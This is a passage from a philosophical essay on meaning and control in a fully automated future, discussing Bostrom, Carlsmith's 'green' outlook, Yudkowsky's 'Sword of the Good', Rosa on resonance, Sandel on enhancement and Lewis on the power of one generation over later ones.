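Alexander finds this gimmicky. In his version, A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest, so B has to climb it to make A happy. But the simplest way for B to spare A the sadness is to talk A out of the pledge. The mourners who want to hear a son speak about his mother didn't form that wish to give him something to do, and nobody would think of talking them out of it. Their wish would make just as much sense if he had plenty of other purposes.

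This suggests that we can distinguish purposes that could survive full automation from gimmicks by asking whether the other person would still want the thing if nobody lacked purpose. A child's drawing that a mother puts on the fridge easily passes this test, and so do festival prayers that a family wants its own members to say. Bostrom thinks a few jobs would pass too. He gave Bi the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians, since people may want a human in those roles even if a machine could do everything the same way. The sentencing judge's job would also pass if a defendant still wanted to answer to a fellow citizen.

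Being needed in this way depends on what other people want, and that may change. Spencer Greenberg, host of Clearer Thinking, says a friend told him she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that she couldn't say the same of all her friends. If a grandmother comes to prefer a machine's conversation to her grandson's, he can't make her need him, even if he is right about the value of human company. Greenberg thinks much of the meaning would disappear if the machine weren't conscious. Bostrom replies that people might simply stop thinking about the question, and that some machines might be conscious. He also wonders whether the revulsion many people feel at machine companions is more than a habit of their generation.

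It may help that people can be wanted without being needed. A grandmother who lives comfortably on her own doesn't need her grandson to visit on Sunday, but she is delighted when he does, and that gives him a good reason to go. Most adult friendships are already like this, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Full automation would, however, remove ties in which one person's welfare depends on another's effort, as a baby's does now.

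### What each answer assumes

The rival answers disagree less about machines than about what makes a life good:

| Answer | What it treats as central to a good life | What people would have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: pleasure and experience texture | Pleasure and contemplation | Effort that makes a difference |
| Bostrom: sociocultural entanglement | Relationships and traditions | Being useful to strangers |
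| Suits | Overcoming challenges for their own sake | Results that matter outside the game |
| Danaher's virtual utopia | Achievement, skill and virtue | Contributing to practical results |
| Yudkowsky | Growing stronger and directing one's own future | Some of the help that superior minds could offer |
| Metz | Producing value, including by serving others | Most of what makes a life meaningful |

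People can combine several rows. Someone could play the violin badly, visit her grandchildren and enjoy sunsets, and on most of these views she would be living well. The loss would fall mainly on people whose lives centre on service, because machines would take over helping strangers most completely. For these people, a pastime such as golf would not be as good.

But a life of service has an aim beyond itself. A doctor who has treated malaria for thirty years wants the disease gone, and if she were sorry to see it go because she would miss being needed, something would have gone wrong with her reasons for treating it. She might well feel lost after the last case, but she would have no reason to wish for another patient. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Amputation of Destiny* when he says that preventing suffering can't give life a lasting meaning, because one day there may be nobody left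 to rescue.

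## How much of the world people should want to control

In Bostrom's solved world, people can change almost anything they dislike, including their own bodies and minds. Most visions of the future with AI head in that direction and treat each gain in control over disease, ageing or scarcity as an improvement. Usually it is one. But their authors rarely defend the general value behind these gains, that a better future is one more fully under control, and someone could reject that value and still want a cure for cancer. (Suleyman's demand for human control over AI is narrower, since people can keep a machine in check without wanting to manage everything else.)

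### Why distrust leads to a wish to steer everything

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this value in "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (2024), a series of ten essays. He was responding mainly to Yudkowsky, whose writing had helped get him worried about AI. In a Stanford lecture on the series, he explained how a certain picture of the world leads people to want to control all of it.

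He calls the picture "deep atheism", a mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. Ordinary atheists think no good being stands behind the world, so nothing guarantees that things will go well if people leave them alone. Deep atheists also doubt that greater intelligence would help. Alien mathematicians would probably agree with human ones, because both respond to the same structure, but on this view values are different. A chess program that keeps improving never decides to help the poor instead. An AI that cared only about paperclips could reflect on its values for a thousand years and end up with only a more refined idea of what counts as a paperclip.

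Deep atheists can't rely on competition either, because it favors anyone willing to give up something good for more power. They also think good outcomes need a very particular arrangement. Only a few of the ways to arrange the matter in a room include happy people, and most contain nothing of value. A deep atheist therefore expects a worthless result if she stops steering. She wants somebody with the right values in charge, and nobody shares her values more fully than she does. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning, taken far enough, would make her afraid of a superintelligent version of her mother.

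Scott Alexander accepts much of this conclusion in "Meditations on Moloch", an essay that Carlsmith discusses. Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value. Alexander's remedy is "a Gardener over the entire universe" who would optimise it for human values, although he admits that central control risks producing a Stalin. Carlsmith finds it awkward that some people who condemn a hypothetical AI for wanting to take over the universe want human values to do the same, so that their only complaint is that the wrong values might win.

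The step about the room is the weak one, and Carlsmith himself calls it a hazy intuition. If a mother stops tidying her daughter's bedroom, the daughter arranges it herself, perhaps badly, but for her own reasons. Nobody planned the English language, and it works well. Letting go often means leaving the outcome to other people, whose choices aren't random. Deep atheism is therefore a good reason to worry about asteroids and badly trained AI systems, but a much weaker reason to run other people's lives.

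### What "green" adds

Carlsmith's alternative is an outlook he calls "green". The name comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, whose five colours he uses as labels for broad attitudes to life. White roughly stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green stands for nature, tradition and a readiness to receive things instead of directing them.

Carlsmith's model in *On green* is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Ogion once calmed a mountain to prevent an earthquake, but otherwise he does very little magic. Other wizards use spells to keep off the rain, while he lets it fall. At wizarding school, his apprentice learns not to change even a pebble until he knows what good and evil will follow.

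People who don't share this outlook tend to translate it into their own terms. They take green as a warning that reformers know too little, that they will violate somebody's rights, or that they are wasting effort on things they can't change. The first and third warnings lose force as knowledge and power grow. Carlsmith thinks green also includes three things that the translations miss:

- **Attunement** is a receptivity to what a situation means, as well as to the facts about it. A woman can know everything about her father's illness and still not notice that he would like to talk about football.
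- **Respect** goes beyond recognising rights. Carlsmith feels that it would be wrong to cut down an ancient redwood casually for timber, though he doesn't ascribe consciousness to it and isn't thinking of any vaccine the forest might yield.
- **Joy in otherness** is the pleasure of meeting something that one hasn't mastered, as in conversation, friendship or dancing with a partner.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended respect for what exists. He thought there was some reason to keep All Souls College, Oxford, where he taught, even if people could replace it with something better, simply because it was valuable and already there. Many people feel the same about the northern white rhinoceros. The last male died in 2018, leaving two females, and people who visit them cry for the species. They don't grieve in the same way for animals that might have evolved but never did.

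Carlsmith criticises green at length. He suspects that his feeling about the redwood depends on its size and charm, and that it might not survive reflection. He also doubts that nature can guide anyone. Some ants raid other colonies and raise the captured young as workers, and if nature includes everything real, it includes chainsaws. Le Guin hoped for a society with a modest standard of living and a steady population. Carlsmith thinks this would be preferable to dystopia or extinction, but that people should aim for something far better.

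These criticisms weaken the case for respect more than the case for joy in otherness. A person who respects a tree because it has survived for two thousand years has to treat the past as some kind of authority, but she only needs somebody else to talk to in order to enjoy a conversation.

### The argument against complete control

The pleasure of meeting something unmastered suggests an argument:

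1. Some goods exist only where the outcome is not settled by one's own will. Being answered by another person is an example.
2. Under complete control, the controller's will settles every outcome.
3. So complete control would remove these goods.
4. People want control partly to secure goods of this kind, such as love and friendship.
5. So complete control would destroy some of what people wanted it for.

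Suppose a man is about to propose to his girlfriend and has a device that will make her say yes. If he uses it, she will say yes, but the decision won't have been hers. A better device wouldn't help, because the problem is his control over her answer.

This differs from the familiar advice that some things come only to people who stop trying. Someone who tries hard to fall asleep will probably lie awake, but she can take a pill, and the sleep it brings is still sleep. The man has no similar way to get an answer from his girlfriend. Only goods like her answer support the first premise, and they are rarer than admirers of spontaneity suggest.

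The first premise also depends on what "settled" means. An answer isn't settled just because it can be predicted. A husband may know after forty years exactly what his wife will say when he asks her to come for a walk, and her yes is still worth having because it is hers. Her answer also isn't settled just because something outside her shaped it. Carlsmith discusses an old story in which God could have had a perfectly obedient world but, for the sake of love, made free creatures who might turn away from him. Carlsmith objects that creatures get their values from somewhere, whether from their maker or some other process, so it is unclear why God couldn't have made them both free and good.

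Dogs are a more familiar example of the same difficulty. People have bred them for friendliness over thousands of years, yet hardly anyone who comes home to a delighted dog thinks the welcome is fake. Perhaps that is because the dog could have preferred someone else in the family, while a partner designed to adore one particular buyer could not have preferred anyone else. The premise is plausible if it means that the answer must come from the other's own judgement, and that the person who wants the answer must not have built that judgement to produce it. Some cases between the dog and the made-to-order partner will be unclear, and these may include AI companions that users can adjust until the companions agree with them.

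Even with its premise corrected, the argument rules out only complete control. It gives no reason to stop at today's level of control, since eliminating malaria, for example, would not take away anyone's ability to refuse a proposal. But it does provide a way to sort new powers, by whether they would let one person determine another person's answer.

### Snow, songs and the unbidden

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa thinks trying to control the world does damage well before control is complete. In *Unavailability* (2018), translated as *The Uncontrollability of the World*, he argues that modern societies try to bring everything within reach, and that a world fully within reach falls silent. *Control Everything*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, lists his four kinds of control: making things visible, reachable, manageable and useful. Someone who counts her steps and scores her sleep,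 for example, is trying to control her own body in these ways.

Rosa calls what people lose "resonance", an encounter in which something affects a person, she responds, and she is changed. His opening example is snow, which people can't order for Christmas morning. They can make it with a snow cannon, but that would excite few children. As Riedenauer (2022) explains in *Krise des Unverfügbaren*, nobody can produce or repeat such experiences at will. But Rosa thinks resonance requires things to be partly controllable, so he doesn't want a world that is wholly out of control either. A book, for example, is partly controllable to someone who can read it but doesn't yet know how it will affect her.

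Rosa's theory explains why people who can play any song sometimes feel that none is worth playing. But music also counts against his stronger claim, that the world falls silent as people gain control over it. Recording gave listeners enormous control over what they hear and when. Songs still move them, though they can't control whether one will. By Rosa's own account, that should be enough for resonance, so most technology threatens it less than he suggests.

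The solved world would be a more serious threat, because people could also control how things affect them. A listener could adjust her brain so that a certain song always made her cry. She would then learn very little about the song from her tears, because they would mostly reflect the setting she had chosen. Wine and candlelight already influence how people respond, and people don't usually think they ruin an evening, but they only make a response more likely rather than guaranteeing it.

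The American philosopher Michael Sandel applies a similar thought to having children. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argues that parents who genetically enhance their children show a drive to mastery and lose sight of life as a gift. He thinks being a parent teaches "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William May. In his view, the main harm lies in the parents' attitude, so it would exist even if the child turned out happy and free. He does not object to medicine that heals.

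Sandel is right that something goes wrong when parents treat a child as a product. But parents can do that with piano lessons as well as with genes, and a couple who chose a gene for good eyesight might be open to everything else about their daughter, who would still grow up to have her own opinions. His distinction between healing and enhancement is also hard to apply to ageing, which makes people ill but happens to everyone.

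The Vatican encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* opposes transhumanism and defends human limits. If dignity doesn't depend on ability, as Pope Leo holds, an enhanced person would be worth no more than anyone else. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks enhanced people would deserve a higher rank. But it isn't by itself a reason to refuse an enhancement, because people can want one for reasons other than dignity, such as being able to hear their grandchildren.

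### Disease and death were limits too

People who defend limits on human control have a bad record on disease. In 1722 a London clergyman, Edmund Massey, preached against smallpox inoculation as a "dangerous and sinful practice", arguing in part that God sends diseases to test or punish people. Smallpox went on killing people until vaccination ended it in the 1970s, and nobody now regards its eradication as the loss of a valuable form of otherness.

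Yudkowsky wrote this objection into a short story, "The Sword of the Good" (2009), which Carlsmith retells. A wizard warns the hero that the Lord of Dark plans to cast a spell that will destroy the balance of nature and put a single will in its place. The warning closely resembles what Le Guin's wizards teach. But the Lord of Dark tells the hero that some people live in castles while others starve, that plague comes in some years and not in others, and that the wizards talk of balance when they can't be bothered to help. He adds that the spell would even bring back the dead, as long as their brains had not decayed, and the hero changes sides.

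The Lord of Dark's complaint is strong, and much of it came from Yudkowsky's own experience. His brother Yehuda died at nineteen. In an essay that Carlsmith thinks may be the best thing Yudkowsky has written, Yudkowsky refuses to say that Yehuda passed on or is at rest, and calls death the enemy, which takes fifty-five million lives a year. Carlsmith spends most of the series warning against control, but here he agrees that bad things can be simply bad, and need not be sacred or part of some larger harmony. He praises the seriousness of people who actually want to win against a disease, and recalls that remembering how much people suffer made him lose his taste for something he had written about letting go.

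The story is much less convincing about who should have the power. It shows that "balance" can be an excuse for idleness, but not that one well-meaning person should control everything. The hero kills a wizard because the spell requires it, without asking why or looking for another way. He then tests the Lord of Dark with a magic sword that kills the unworthy but detects only intentions. The Lord passes, and the hero lets him remake the world. Carlsmith objects that nobody elected this ruler and nobody could remove him. But he allows that Yudkowsky may have wanted readers to be suspicious, and notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere proposed that the makers of a superintelligence carry out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection.

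Transhumanists have another reply, the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006. If someone thinks more of something would be bad, they ask her whether less would be good. If she says no, she has to explain why the present amount is right. Someone who thinks it would be bad to live to 150, but doesn't want life expectancy to fall to 50, may just be used to current lifespans.

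The test works well against a general preference for limits, since few people who praise acceptance would give up antibiotics to have more limits to accept. It works less well against the argument from being answered, because many people would be glad if advertisers, cults and jealous husbands had less control over what other people want than they have today. So someone who objects to controlling other people's responses isn't just attached to the status quo.

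Rosa's and Sandel's arguments don't refute the case for ending diseases, and probably not the case for slowing ageing either. A woman of three hundred still couldn't control whether the person she loved loved her back. The main worry about very long lives is that one generation might never hand over power to the next.

### Control over later generations

C. S. Lewis, whom Carlsmith quotes at length, saw that danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), although he expected it to come from eugenics and scientific education. Lewis argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is always the power of some people over others, and that much of it is the power of earlier generations over later ones. He thought one generation would eventually learn to shape human nature, and a small group within it, whom he called the conditioners, would decide what everyone after them valued. Later generations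 might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how people would use them.

Parents and teachers have always tried to pass on their values. Lewis thought the conditioners would differ in having far more power and in believing that no higher morality bound them. A traditional teacher passed on a morality that bound him as well as his pupils, which Lewis compared to old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would shape people for purposes those people knew nothing about, as a poultry-keeper does with his birds. Lewis concluded that without belief in objective values, ruling others could only be tyranny.

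The comparison with the poultry-keeper is powerful, but the conclusion gives too much importance to belief in objective values. An inquisitor believes in objective values and thinks they bind him too, but his certainty may make him more willing to set everyone else's values permanently. A conditioner who doubted that morality was objective might hesitate. Lewis's point about power doesn't depend on his view of morality. If a few people decided what billions would care about, the billions would have no say in it, whatever the few believed.

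As Carlsmith describes his view, the economist Robin Hanson argues for less control. Human values have changed greatly over the centuries, mostly without anyone reasoning their way to the change, and would keep changing even without AI. People today are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix their descendants' values, so perhaps people today should not try to fix the values of their own descendants.

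Carlsmith replies that this gladness proves little, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If people carelessly created a future full of beings who loved causing pain, those beings would be grateful that nobody had interfered. He suggests asking whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a better argument could have persuaded him that he was wrong, preventing abolition would have defeated his own deeper aims. Any generation therefore has a selfish reason for restraint, since it too may be wrong about something it would later want corrected.

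Nor does he think that influencing the future has to be tyranny. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. The example shows that choosing who will exist differs from manipulating someone who already does. It doesn't remove Lewis's worry, because Bill's values would still come from a choice he had no part in. (With AI systems the choice is unavoidable. A company that trains a model has to give it values of some kind, and one that pays no attention to them is still responsible for the result.)

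### Whether the powerful could hold back

If people gain great power over nature and one another, they could decide not to use all of it. Carlsmith hopes that people in a wise future would sometimes hold back, as Ogion does when he lets the rain fall. His other example is Prospero in *The Tempest*, who promises to break his staff and drown his book of magic. Prospero is a less encouraging example than he looks, because he gives up magic at the end of the play, when he has his enemies at his mercy and his daughter is engaged to the man he picked for her.

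People already practise restraint. Many parents could read their teenagers' messages but choose not to. Restraint gets harder when rivals don't hold back, as with the two firms that both automate. Alexander wanted a universal Gardener because he thought competition would defeat everyone who showed restraint. Restraint would matter most in a power able to stop all such competition, and nobody would be left to enforce it.

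Declining to use a power also doesn't restore the situation before anyone had it. Sandel observes that as genetic tests spread, parents become responsible for what used to be chance. A couple who decline a test have made a decision, and other people may blame them for it. Similarly, a government that could control the weather but left it alone couldn't blame a drought on bad luck. It would have to answer to farmers whose crops failed, even if it was right not to intervene.

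The most serious difficulty is that people who are free only because someone powerful leaves them alone are still in that person's power. A kind slave-owner may never give an order, but his slaves still have to stay on good terms with him. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination and think it wrong even when the master never interferes. The same problem affects the goods that the argument against complete control is meant to protect. If a man has a device that can change his wife's mind and has promised never to use it, her answers are her own only as long as he keeps his promise, so she would be right to want the device destroyed.

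Restraint by the powerful is therefore valuable but not enough. People whose answers matter also need some power of their own, which the powerful can't take back when they dislike the answer. Carlsmith mentions the older political remedies, including individual rights and checks and balances, and these suit the problem better than Ogion's good character. A mother may let her sixteen-year-old son make most of his own decisions, but she can change her mind. When he turns eighteen, the law takes that power away from her, whether or not she thinks he is ready. A generation that could shape its successors' values would need a similar point, after which those successors could revise what it taught them and change the machines it left behind. Some of them would use that freedom badly, and a generation that found this unacceptable would have to keep the power itself.
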